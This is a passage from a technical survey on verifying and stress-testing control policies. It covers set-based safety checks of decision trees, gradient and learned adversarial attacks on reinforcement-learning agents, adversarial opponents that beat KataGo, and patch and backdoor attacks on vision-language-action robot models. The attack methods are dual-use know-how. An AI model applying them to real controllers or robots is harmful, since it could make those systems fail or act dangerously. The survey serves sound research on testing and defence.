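The Z3 formulas describe the plant only at the moments when the policy acts. A real plant keeps moving in between, so a drone might leave its permitted corridor just after one decision and return just before the next. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, give the first algorithm that checks a tree-controlled system at every instant. It works with sets of states instead of single runs:

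1. Start with the set of all possible start states.
2. Send the set down the tree. If the whole set falls on one side of a test, it follows that branch. If it straddles the threshold, cut it in two and send one piece down each branch.
3. At each leaf, compute every state that the piece can pass through while the plant applies the leaf's action until the next decision.
4. Check these states against the unsafe set, then return to step 2 with each piece.

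The original braking tree shows how this works. As before, the obstacle stands still, the brakes slow the car by 6 m/s every second, and the policy decides every half second. Suppose the car starts with a gap of 36 to 40 m and a speed of 14 to 16 m/s.

All of these states lie in the coasting leaf. In half a second the car covers 7 to 8 m, so the gap is then between 28 and 33 m. This set straddles the threshold at 30 m, and the algorithm cuts it:

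- If the gap is 28 to 30 m, the tree brakes. The car needs at most 16²/12, or about 21.3 m, to stop, so it stops with more than 6 m to spare.
- If the gap is above 30 m and at most 33 m, the tree coasts for another half second. The gap is then still above 22 m, the tree brakes, and the car stops at least 0.6 m before the obstacle.

The tree therefore never crashes from any of these start states. The proof covers infinitely many runs with only two sets.

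The box of gaps from 28 to 33 m and speeds from 14 to 16 m/s contains some impossible states. For example, a car at 33 m and 16 m/s would have had to start at 41 m. The true set of reachable states is slanted because faster cars have come closer, so the box also includes corners that no car can reach. These extra states do no harm here, but in longer runs they can make a safe policy look unsafe.

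### Keeping the sets tight

Few plants are as simple as this car. Schilling and colleagues describe the moving set with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error. For example, x² − x + 1 with an error of ±0.5, for x between −1 and 1, describes the values from 0.25 to 3.5. The polynomial can curve and slant with the true set, so it keeps relations between variables that a box would lose.

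Time is a variable in these polynomials. The program substitutes the whole interval between two decisions for time to get all the states along the way, and checks whether any are in the unsafe set. To get the states at the next decision, it substitutes the end of the interval, and it runs those states through the tree again.

The method loses precision mainly when it cuts a set at a threshold. Cutting a curved set exactly is hard, so the program encloses the set in a box and cuts the box instead. The box adds states that the system cannot reach, and these carry forward into every later set. Dividing the start set into smaller parts helps, because each part is more likely to cross a threshold all at once. The program also skips the cut when every leaf the set reaches holds the same action.

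König and colleagues use boxes for the entire calculation. They move each box with interval arithmetic, which calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each variable separately. Each step takes little computation, but the relations between variables are lost. They may therefore have struggled to prove cart-pole trees safe for 200 steps partly because the boxes were too loose, and not only because the trees were unsafe.

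### Extending a result to unlimited time

Some of these proofs extend from a fixed number of decisions to all future time. At the start of each control period, the program compares the current set of states with the sets from the starts of earlier periods. If the earlier sets contain the current one, the plant can't reach any new states from it. Once this is true of every remaining set, the program has found a fixpoint, and the sets computed so far contain every state the system can reach.

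The comparison has to use the computed sets, including their impossible states. It is valid because the program has already followed every state in the earlier sets through the plant, possible or not. Schilling and colleagues run the comparison only after a cut, when the new sets are boxes, because checking whether one set contains another is easy for boxes but hard for Taylor models. The comparison does not apply if the plant or the policy changes with time, as when a drone follows a timed flight plan.

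### How hard the problem is

A program can scan a single tree's decisions in time proportional to the number of leaves. Checking whole runs is much harder. Schilling and colleagues prove that the reach-avoid problem is undecidable when time is unlimited, so no program can answer it correctly in every case. This holds even for the simplest possible plant, in which the action directly sets how fast each state variable changes.

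The proof builds a tree that behaves like a computer program. One state variable holds the number of the current instruction, and two others serve as counters. The tree's tests find the current instruction and check whether a counter is zero. The leaf's action then adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it or jumps to another instruction. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program. A method that could always predict whether such a system reaches its goal could therefore predict whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

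The problem for this simple plant is PSPACE-complete when the number of decisions is limited. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though solving it may take an enormous amount of time. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones in the previous section, and most computer scientists believe they are harder.

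Checking whole runs can take a long time because the number of sets can grow with each decision. A tree with L leaves can split one set into as many as L pieces at each decision, so there can be up to L^k sets after k decisions. With 5 leaves and 10 decisions, that is up to 9,765,625 sets.

Real runs usually stay far below this limit. The cart-pole tree that Schilling and colleagues checked has 3 leaves, and its proof covers 25 decisions, so the limit is about 850 billion sets, but the program finished in under a minute. They found that the size of the tree matters less than how often the moving set straddles a boundary between different actions, because many leaves share an action and some are never reached.

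### Experiments with single trees

Schilling and colleagues tested their method on four systems, using decision trees that imitate neural networks. The systems included a quadrotor drone that must follow a corridor to its end, a two-part pendulum called the acrobot that must swing its free end up to a given height, and a mountain car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The running times in the paper's table don't match those in its text.

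| System | Nodes in the tree | What they proved | Time in the table | Time in the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadrotor | 177 | Reaches the end without leaving the corridor | 84 s | 6.5 min |
| Cart-pole | 5 | The pole stays close to upright for ever | 15 s | 40 s |
| Acrobot, first tree | 7 | Reaches the required height | 101 s | 100 s |
| Acrobot, second tree | 9 | Reaches the required height | 113 s | 112 s |
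| Mountain car | 9 | Reaches the top within 132 steps | 7 s | 16 s |

The cart-pole tree is short enough to read. It pushes the cart left if the pole leans left by more than a small amount or is falling left faster than a set speed, and otherwise pushes it right. The fixpoint test succeeded only for the pole's angle and rate of turn, the two variables the tree uses. The proof therefore guarantees that the pole stays up, but not that the cart stays on a track of limited length.

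Other researchers had already verified the quadrotor's original neural network. They had to divide the start set into 16 parts, and each part took between 10 and 59 minutes, for a total of between 2.7 and 15.7 hours. The tree needed no such division, and even the longer of its two reported times is a small fraction of that total. However, the two proofs used different methods as well as different policies, so the tree's structure may not explain the whole difference.

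A general tool for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches did badly on the same trees. On cart-pole, it handled the first four decisions in 22 seconds but got stuck on the fifth, the first that required it to cut the set.

Schilling and colleagues acknowledge that these are fairly simple control tasks. They also tried cart-pole with the pole hanging down at the start, so the policy has to swing it up before balancing it. Their first attempt to verify the tree on this task failed, which leaves open whether it was safe.

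### Mapping the safe start states

The methods above give one answer for a whole set of start states. If the answer is "unsafe", an engineer may still want to know which starts are safe. Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani, in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*, build a map of safe and unsafe starts. They pick a random state that the map doesn't yet cover and simulate the run from there until it reaches the goal or breaks a constraint. A linear program then widens this run into a tube of runs that pass through the same leaves and have the same outcome. They add the start of the tube to the map as a safe or an unsafe region, then repeat the procedure.

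Every part of a tube stays inside one leaf, so no set needs to be split. However, a full map may need a great many tubes, and the method requires a plant whose motion is linear within each region.

Sadraddini and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum next to a springy wall, using VIPER trees of several depths. The trees handled the wall very well. They did badly when the pendulum leaned away from the wall and moved slowly, because the constant push from a leaf was too crude for the manoeuvre. The network that the trees were trained to imitate was too large for the method to check.

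### Predicate abstraction for ensembles

When a policy adds up the scores of many trees, it has too many regions to follow one by one, so Jain and colleagues group the states using predicate abstraction. They choose a few true-or-false statements about the state, such as "the gap is at most 30 m". All states for which the same statements are true form one abstract state.

The method draws an arrow from abstract state A to abstract state B if the policy can move the plant from at least one state in A to at least one state in B. The tool Veritas, described in the previous section, checks whether each arrow exists. To allow this, its input contains two copies of the state variables, one for the present state and one for the next. If no path of arrows leads from a start state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe for runs of any length.

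A path to an unsafe state may be a false alarm. Suppose a slow car can get from "far" to "near", and a fast car can get from "near" to "crash". The arrows then form a path from "far" to "crash", even if no single car can follow it. In that case the method adds a statement that separates the two cars, such as one about speed, and tries again.

The benchmarks include a block-stacking problem called Blocksworld, a delivery problem called Transport, and Beluga, which is based on logistics at Airbus. In Beluga, aircraft parts arrive by plane in one order, the factory needs them in another, and the policy must never fill every storage rack. Jain and colleagues trained ensembles of 5 to 30 trees to imitate neural networks on these problems, and discarded any that failed in simulation.

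The ensembles mostly matched their teachers' performance, although Beluga was sometimes difficult. They were faster to verify in all but one case, often by a factor of ten or much more. For several problems, the method proved an ensemble safe, sometimes within seconds, but the check of its teacher had not finished after 12 hours.

### Symbolic search

Schubert and Höller, in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, avoid false alarms by keeping the exact set of reachable states. They store it compactly in a decision diagram like those in the previous section. The search begins with the start states. In each round it checks the current set for unsafe states, drops those that have reached the goal, and groups the rest by the action the policy takes. It then applies each action to its group and combines the results. If a round produces no new states, the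 policy is safe.

To split the set, the search needs the states in which the policy takes each action. Schubert and Höller first worked these out for the whole state space in advance. One of their shortcuts stops adding up trees once the leading action can't lose. For example, if one action has 10 points, another has −3, and the remaining trees can close that 13-point gap by at most 12, the first action is certain to win.

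Even so, this preparation often took far longer than the search. The best variant computes the policy's choices only for the states the search has just reached. The table compares this variant with predicate abstraction on some of the harder problems, with limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The number after a problem's name indicates its size.

| Problem | Ensemble | Predicate abstraction | Symbolic search, best variant |
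| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld-6 | 10 trees, depth 10 | 2,118 s | 12 s |
| Blocksworld-6 | 20 trees, depth 8 | 3,153 s | 138 s |
| Blocksworld-8 | 5 trees, depth 6 | Not solved | 10 s |
| Blocksworld-8 | 30 trees, depth 8 | 12,140 s | 1,459 s |
| Transport | 10 trees, depth 4 | 1,075 s | 2 s |
| Transport | 20 trees, depth 15 | Not solved | Not solved |

The ten-tree policy for Transport is unsafe, and the other solved policies in the table are safe. Over all 30 policies in the benchmark, the best variant solved 27 and predicate abstraction solved 26, so the gain is mostly in speed. Working out the policy's choices in advance was slower on most of the larger problems, but it solved two that neither of the other methods solved, including the last one in the table. One Blocksworld-8 policy remains undecided, because the search showed only that it has no unsafe run of up to 28 steps.

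Symbolic search stores each state as a string of bits, so it needs bounded integer state variables. Predicate abstraction also works with continuous variables. Jain and colleagues used it on the wall-avoiding robot, which senses its distance to obstacles with a laser. They replaced the robot's nonlinear sensor equations with a simpler over-approximation. A proof of safety therefore also holds for the original equations, but an unsafe run found this way may not be possible under them.

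## Finding adversarial inputs to a neural policy

A deep network usually has too many linear regions to list, so testers tend to start by searching for a single unsafe input. This works on networks of almost any size.

### Choosing what an attacker can do

The tester first needs a threat model, which describes what an attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows about the network. The attacker doesn't have to be a person. For example, a tester can treat a sensor as the attacker to find the effect of the worst possible sensor error.

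| What the attacker changes | Example for a car |
| --- | --- |
| The observation | The sensor reports a gap 2 m longer than the real one |
| The action | The brakes deliver less force than the policy requested |
| The surroundings | Someone puts a printed sticker on a road sign |
| Another agent | The driver ahead speeds up and slows down in an unusual pattern |

A false observation affects the true state only through the policy's actions. For example, a GPS error of 5 m makes the policy steer toward the wrong place. Another driver can change the true state directly, but can affect what the policy observes only by doing things that a real car can do.

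The change to the input must be limited because no policy that relies on its sensors is safe against unlimited false readings. If the sensor always reports a gap of 100 m, even a perfect braking policy will hit the obstacle. The most common limit, often called the budget, lets each input change by at most ε. Another limit applies to the total change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels by a large amount. A sticker might be limited by its area, and an opponent in a game is limited by the rules.

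A white-box attacker has the network's weights. A gray-box attacker can run the network on any input and read its output, and a black-box attacker sees only the actions. An attacker with less access can train a separate network for the same task, find adversarial inputs for it, and hope they also work on the original. People who test their own policies normally have the weights, and it makes sense to use them, because a policy that withstands only attackers who know little may fail once somebody copies it.

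### Following the gradient

The gradient of a network's output shows how fast the output rises as each input increases. The two-neuron network from the first section must now keep y at most 1. At (0.2, 0.1) both neurons are on and y = 2·x1 = 0.4, so the gradient is (2, 0). Increasing x1 raises y, and a small change in x2 does not affect it.

The fast gradient sign method moves every input by the full ε in the direction that raises a chosen quantity J:

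x̃ = x + ε · sign(gradient of J at x).

Here J is y. With ε = 0.4, the method moves from (0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.1), where y = 1.2, so one step breaks the limit.

If J were linear with weights w, this step would give the largest possible increase in J, which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A network that reads four 84 × 84 images has 28,224 inputs, so thousands of changes that are each too small to see can add up to a large effect.

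In a ReLU network, the gradient is accurate only within the current linear region, so a long step can overshoot. For example, a network with one input x and output max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 0.3) rises to a peak of 0.3 at x = 0.3 and then falls. From x = 0.1, a single step of 0.5 leads to x = 0.6, where the output is 0, while steps of 0.1 reach the peak after two moves.

Projected gradient attacks take many short steps:

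1. Compute the gradient at the current input.
2. Take a short step in the direction that raises J.
3. If the new input is outside the allowed range, move it to the nearest allowed point.
4. Repeat, and keep the worst input found.

This attack can also fail. Suppose the attacker may use any input in the square and starts at (−0.5, 0). Both neurons are off there, so y and its gradient are zero and the attack stalls, even though (1, 0) gives y = 2. The same happens from any start in the left-hand triangle, which covers a quarter of the square. From almost anywhere else, short steps lead to the side x1 = 1, where y is 2. Testers therefore restart the attack from several random points. With five starts, the chance that all stall is (1/4)^5, or about 0.1%.

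Random sampling also works well in this example. The unsafe inputs cover 31.25% of the square, so ten uniform draws would all miss them only about 2.4% of the time. But if the unsafe region covered one millionth of the domain, 10,000 draws would all miss it about 99% of the time. A gradient attack can still find such a region if the slopes around it lead there.

Gradients don't help in attacking a decision tree, because its output is constant inside each box. The attacks on tree ensembles described earlier therefore search over combinations of leaves.

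### The first attacks on game-playing networks

Most game-playing policies choose from a short list of actions, so there is no single output to increase. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, assumed that the policy's preferred action was good and used the gradient sign method to make it less likely. Some of their policies always took the highest-scoring action, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere because a tiny change in the scores rarely changes which is highest. The researchers therefore converted the scores into probabilities to compute the attack.

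"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" tested policies for four Atari games, trained with three algorithms. Pixel brightness ran from 0 to 1, and in many cases changing each pixel by 0.001 cut the score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image can't store a difference that small, so saving the frame in that format would normally erase the attack. The result shows how sensitive the networks were, but an attacker who could alter only ordinary images would need larger changes.

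Larger changes to a few pixels were often even more effective. In Pong, one such attack drew a fake ball below the real one. Attacks also transferred between networks, although they were weaker the less the attacker knew about the target. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) mapped the actions that a network chose for slightly altered versions of a single game frame, and found that small changes to the frame could change the action drastically.

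### The worst action and the worst run

All of these attacks treat each decision separately. Suppose a delivery robot should go straight on at a junction, but a false reading can make it turn left or right. If it turns left, it hits a kerb and loses 1 point. If it turns right, it loses nothing, because it would normally turn round at the end of the passage. But a second false reading there could send it down a staircase, where it would lose 100 points.

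An attacker that considers only the immediate loss sends the robot left. It can look further ahead using the policy's own Q-values, the estimates of future reward that VIPER also uses, but this does not help. Q-values are estimated on the assumption that all later readings are correct, so turning right still seems harmless. The attacker has to plan its own future interference to find the staircase.

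Many attacks have nevertheless used Q-values. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) corrected a mistake in an earlier Q-value attack, which had evaluated both the state and the action at the false observation. The attack should evaluate the action the policy takes after the false observation, but in the true state, because the plant is still in that state. The paper also introduced two attacks that don't need the Q-values from training. One changes the action as much as possible, and the other, Robust Sarsa, learns its own Q-values by watching the policy.

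The same paper sets out the general problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In each true state s, the attacker chooses a false observation ŝ from an allowed set B(s). The policy chooses its action from ŝ, but the plant moves from s. For a fixed policy, the worst total reward an attacker can force, V(s), satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of the expected value of [r + γ·V(s′)],

where r is the reward at this step, s′ is the next true state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

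This has the same form as the equation for an ordinary decision problem. The attacker's "action" is the false observation, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. The best attacker is therefore a policy too. A program can compute it exactly for a small system, and reinforcement learning can approximate it for a larger one.

Designing a good policy for this setting is harder. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the policy that is best without an attacker earns no reward, because the attacker can always make it take the wrong action. A policy that ignores its observations and acts at random earns some reward. They also prove that sometimes no single policy does best from every state.

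### Learned attackers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network as the attacker in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The attacker learns by running the policy and observing the rewards, without using the policy's weights or gradients.

They first showed that a policy can be vulnerable even without a neural network. In a small grid world, they stored the best policy exactly in a table. An attacker that could shift the observed position by one square made this policy run into a trap repeatedly. A policy that remembered its past observations avoided almost all the harm.

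When observations are images, this kind of attacker has to learn how to alter thousands of pixels. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces PA-AD, in which a learned "director" chooses how the policy's action should change and an "actor" uses gradients to find the false observation that pushes it furthest that way. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one of the best attacks always pushes as far as the budget allows in some direction, so the director only needs to learn which direction. This is a much smaller learning problem, because an Atari game has at most 18 actions. However, PA-AD needs white-box access.

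The table shows average rewards for four simulated robots whose reward comes mainly from moving forwards. Their policies had no special protection. Each normalised sensor reading could change by at most ε.

| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, one leg | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker, two legs | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
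| HalfCheetah, two legs | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant, four legs | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The Ant policy keeps over 90% of its reward under random noise, so a tester who tried only noise would think it was fairly robust. Under the Robust Sarsa attack it hardly moves forwards, and the learned attacker makes it go backwards.

The general learned attacker mostly failed on Atari games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, it reduced one policy's score only from 21 to 20, while PA-AD reduced it to −21 with the same budget. Sun and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained director would find the best attack, but training is imperfect in practice, and PA-AD did worse than the simpler learned attacker on HalfCheetah. A reward measured under attack therefore shows only that the worst case is at least that bad.

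### Training against attacks

Adversarial training defends a policy by attacking it during training so that it learns to withstand attacks. In the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, simple versions of this method often made policies perform worse. When the Hopper policy was attacked in half of its training steps, its reward without any attack fell from about 3,168 to 174.

Their alternative, SA-PPO, adds a penalty for the largest change in the action that an allowed false observation can cause. It builds on PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The penalty follows from a theorem that the most an attacker can reduce the total reward is at most

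2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D.

R is the largest reward in a single step, and D is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is a very weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, total rewards lie between −100 and 100, so they can differ by at most 200, but the bound is 19,802·D, which is only informative if D is below about 0.01. The penalty still helped in practice. The best-protected Hopper policy kept a reward of about 1,400 under the strongest attack tested, compared with 734 for the unprotected one.

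Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead alternated between training the policy and training the attacker, a method called ATLA. The strongest version of ATLA also gives the policy memory and adds a penalty like the one in SA-PPO. Sun and colleagues later replaced ATLA's attacker with PA-AD, called the result PA-ATLA, and compared it with ATLA and SA-PPO.

| Robot | Training method | No attack | Learned attacker | PA-AD |
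| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 1,529 | 2,521 |

All three methods improved on the unprotected policies, whose rewards PA-AD had reduced to −2,580 for Ant and 160 for Hopper. However, Ant trained with ATLA looked robust against earlier attacks but lost almost all of its reward under PA-AD. PA-ATLA did best against PA-AD, the attack used in its training, but the older learned attack did more damage than PA-AD to Hopper trained this way. These results suggest that a policy's score against known attacks is a poor guide to its score against a new one.

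In the 2020 experiments, one Pong network trained with a version of the penalty kept a perfect score of 21 under a ten-step gradient attack. However, the computed bounds could not guarantee that any of its actions would stay the same under every allowed change.

### Opponents that cause failures

In many settings an attacker can't alter the policy's observations directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked in *Adversarial Policies* whether an opponent could cause failures just by moving its own body. They used simulated robot games in which the policies had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. They trained a new opponent against each of these "victim" policies with reinforcement learning, using less than 3% as many time steps as the victim's own training.

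In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of games. The adversarial blocker never stood up but won 86%. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's observation of its opponent with a fixed value. This "blind" runner did worse against the normal blocker but won 99% of games against the adversarial one, so the attack worked through the runner's observations of its opponent. Blockers that moved randomly or lay motionless won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behavior alone wasn't enough to beat the runner.

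The method was less effective when falling over meant losing. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. The method was even less effective in games between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary has more power when it controls more of the numbers the victim observes.

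Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%. A runner trained only against this blocker lost its ability to play against a normal one. Training against both kinds largely avoided this, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from about 48% to 57%. When the researchers attacked the retrained runners again, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first had. They did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, so the retraining had at least removed the easiest way to confuse it.

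### The attacks on KataGo

These robots were not especially skilled, so better players might not have had the same weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go-playing program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

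The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary.

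The second adversary got KataGo to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won all 1,048 games against the protected version without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of games against the original version at 10 million visits. Its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Even amateurs could beat the adversary at Go, but it beat KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness. Human experts could learn its strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training.

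*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added ring positions to its training games. For the second, the researchers trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each.

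| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Another ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from capturing one stone in return. All the other attacks are variants of the ring. To a human, these variants differ only slightly and are equally easy to stop, but training the programs on some of them did not reliably protect against the next.

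The defences made attacks harder. The December 2023 version of KataGo handled the original ring attack well. After nine rounds of training, the final program beat all the earlier attackers in the series, and the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games against it at 4,096 visits. But at 512 visits, that attacker won 81% of games after using less than 5% of the defender's training computation.

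Some of the defenders in the middle of the series seemed robust because the attackers trained against them won few games, but the final attacker beat them all. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training and that these defenders were no more robust than the last defender. An attack may therefore fail because the attacker was poorly trained, even when the policy is not robust.

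Protecting a program against one fixed attack took much less computation than finding new attacks. In the nine-round experiment, the attacking side used 18 times as much computation as the defending side. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, and that faster ways of finding attacks would help.

### Robots that follow written instructions

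A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Most of the recent attacks on these models place a printed pattern, called a patch, where the camera can see it. The earlier observation attacks could change the input differently at every step, but a printed patch is fixed, so the same pattern has to work from many viewpoints.

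*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that disrupts the model's internal representation of the scene and weakens the match between the image and the instruction. Because the attack targets these rather than a particular movement, it needs no prior knowledge of the robot arm or the model's design. In LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, the patch substantially increased the failure rate of leading models, and a defence by the same researchers reduced the damage. A failed task isn't necessarily dangerous, though, since a robot that stops also fails.

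*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an attack that tries to make the robot perform a movement of the attacker's choice whenever the patch is in view. This is more worrying because the attacker can choose a harmful movement. An image generator makes the patch look like an ordinary object or design. One version of the attack uses the model's gradients, while another uses only the movements the model predicts from its input images and instructions.

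An attacker can also plant a hidden weakness, called a backdoor, during training and trigger it later. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) cites one such attack, BadVLA, from 2025. Tests that make only small changes to ordinary images may never contain the trigger.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents what it describes as the first universal physical attack that works across different designs of these models. It also reports tests on real robots, where lighting, distance and camera angle can make a patch that works in simulation fail.

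## Searching whole runs for failures and estimating their rate

A policy can fail without any attacker, simply because a run starts in an awkward state or another driver does something unusual. To find such failures, testers simulate whole runs and vary the circumstances. Falsification of a closed loop repeats four steps:

1. Describe a scenario by a list of numbers, such as the starting gap, the starting speed and the strength of the wind.
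2. Simulate the policy and the plant in that scenario.
3. Score how close the run came to breaking the specification.
4. Let an optimiser choose the next scenario, aiming for a lower score.

A score below zero means the run violated the specification and is therefore a counterexample. The method needs only a simulator, so it works with networks of any size and with plants whose equations nobody has written down.

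### Scoring a run

For the rule "keep the gap above 5 m", the score is the smallest value of gap − 5 during the run. The original braking tree never hits a stationary obstacle if it starts with a gap of 36 to 40 m and a speed of 14 to 16 m/s, as the set-based check showed earlier. It does not always stay 5 m away, however. These are its scores at a starting speed of 16 m/s:

| Starting gap | Gap when the tree first brakes | Smallest gap | Score |
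| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 m | 28 m | 6.7 m | 1.7 |
| 37 m | 29 m | 7.7 m | 2.7 |
| 38 m | 30 m | 8.7 m | 3.7 |
| 38.5 m | 22.5 m | 1.2 m | −3.8 |
| 40 m | 24 m | 2.7 m | −2.3 |

From 38 m, the car is exactly 30 m away after half a second, so the tree brakes. From 38.5 m it is still 30.5 m away, so the tree coasts for another 8 m. The score therefore rises slowly up to 38 m and then drops suddenly. An optimiser that starts at 37 m and accepts only lower scores would move down to 36 m and stay there, missing the failures above 38 m. Random sampling does better here, because about 29% of the scenarios in this range fail.

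Signal temporal logic extends the score to more complicated rules:

- The score of a comparison such as "the gap is at least 5 m" is its margin, gap − 5.
- The score of "A and B" is the smaller of the two scores, and that of "A or B" is the larger.
- The score of "not A" is the score of A with its sign reversed.
- The score of "always A" over a time interval is the smallest score of A in that interval.
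- The score of "eventually A" is the largest.

Suppose that whenever the gap is below 20 m, the speed must fall to 10 m/s within three seconds. The score at each moment is the larger of gap − 20 and the highest value of 10 − speed over the next three seconds. The run's score is the lowest of these scores over time. The choice of units matters here too, because if one quantity runs to thousands and another to tens, the score may hardly reflect one of them.

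*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Each scenario consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. The score is 120 minus the car's peak speed in the first 20 seconds, so a negative score means the car broke the limit. With full throttle at only the first three points, the car peaks at 119.6 and scores 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and scores −0.2.

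### Choosing the next scenario

| Method | How it chooses | What speaks for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | Draws each scenario independently | Easy to run in parallel, and also gives a failure rate |
| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then tries a scenario where the model predicts a low score or is very uncertain | Needs few simulations when there are only a few parameters |
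| Evolutionary search | Keeps the worst scenarios, combines them and alters them at random | Copes with jumps in the score and can find several kinds of failure |
| Tree search | Chooses disturbances one step at a time and returns to promising points in a run | Makes use of the order of events |
| Adaptive stress testing | Chooses disturbances step by step and prefers likely ones | Finds failures that could plausibly happen |

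A specification often has several parts, and a single model of the overall score can fail to distinguish them. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes a form of Bayesian optimisation that models each part separately and combines the predictions. It also describes an evolutionary method that joins the start of one recorded run to the end of another where the two are in similar states. The joined run may be impossible, so the tester has to check it against the policy's real behaviour.

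Some testers train a second policy to change the traffic or the weather during a run. This policy can learn to cause collisions, but it may also learn to change the weather impossibly fast. The methods that Mazouni and colleagues reviewed used hand-written rules to prevent this.

For neural controllers, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a search with two loops. The inner loop makes small changes to a scenario to lower its score. The outer loop measures how much of the network's behaviour the tests have covered and uses this to find new places to search, which helps the search leave dead ends like the one at 36 m. However, Mazouni and colleagues note doubts about whether the share of neurons that a test activates is a useful guide to failures.

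### Looking for the most likely failure

The run with the lowest score may almost never happen. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into our lane too late for any policy to avoid the crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely run that ends in failure.

Their method needs a probability model of the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other aircraft. If x_t is the disturbance at step t and s_t is the state, the aim is to maximise

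p(x_0 | s_0) · p(x_1 | s_1) · p(x_2 | s_2) · …

over all runs that end in failure. A reinforcement learning program chooses the disturbances and receives a reward of log p(x_t | s_t) at each step. At the end it gets a fixed bonus if the policy failed, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the run missed a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so with a large enough bonus, the highest total reward belongs to the most likely failure.

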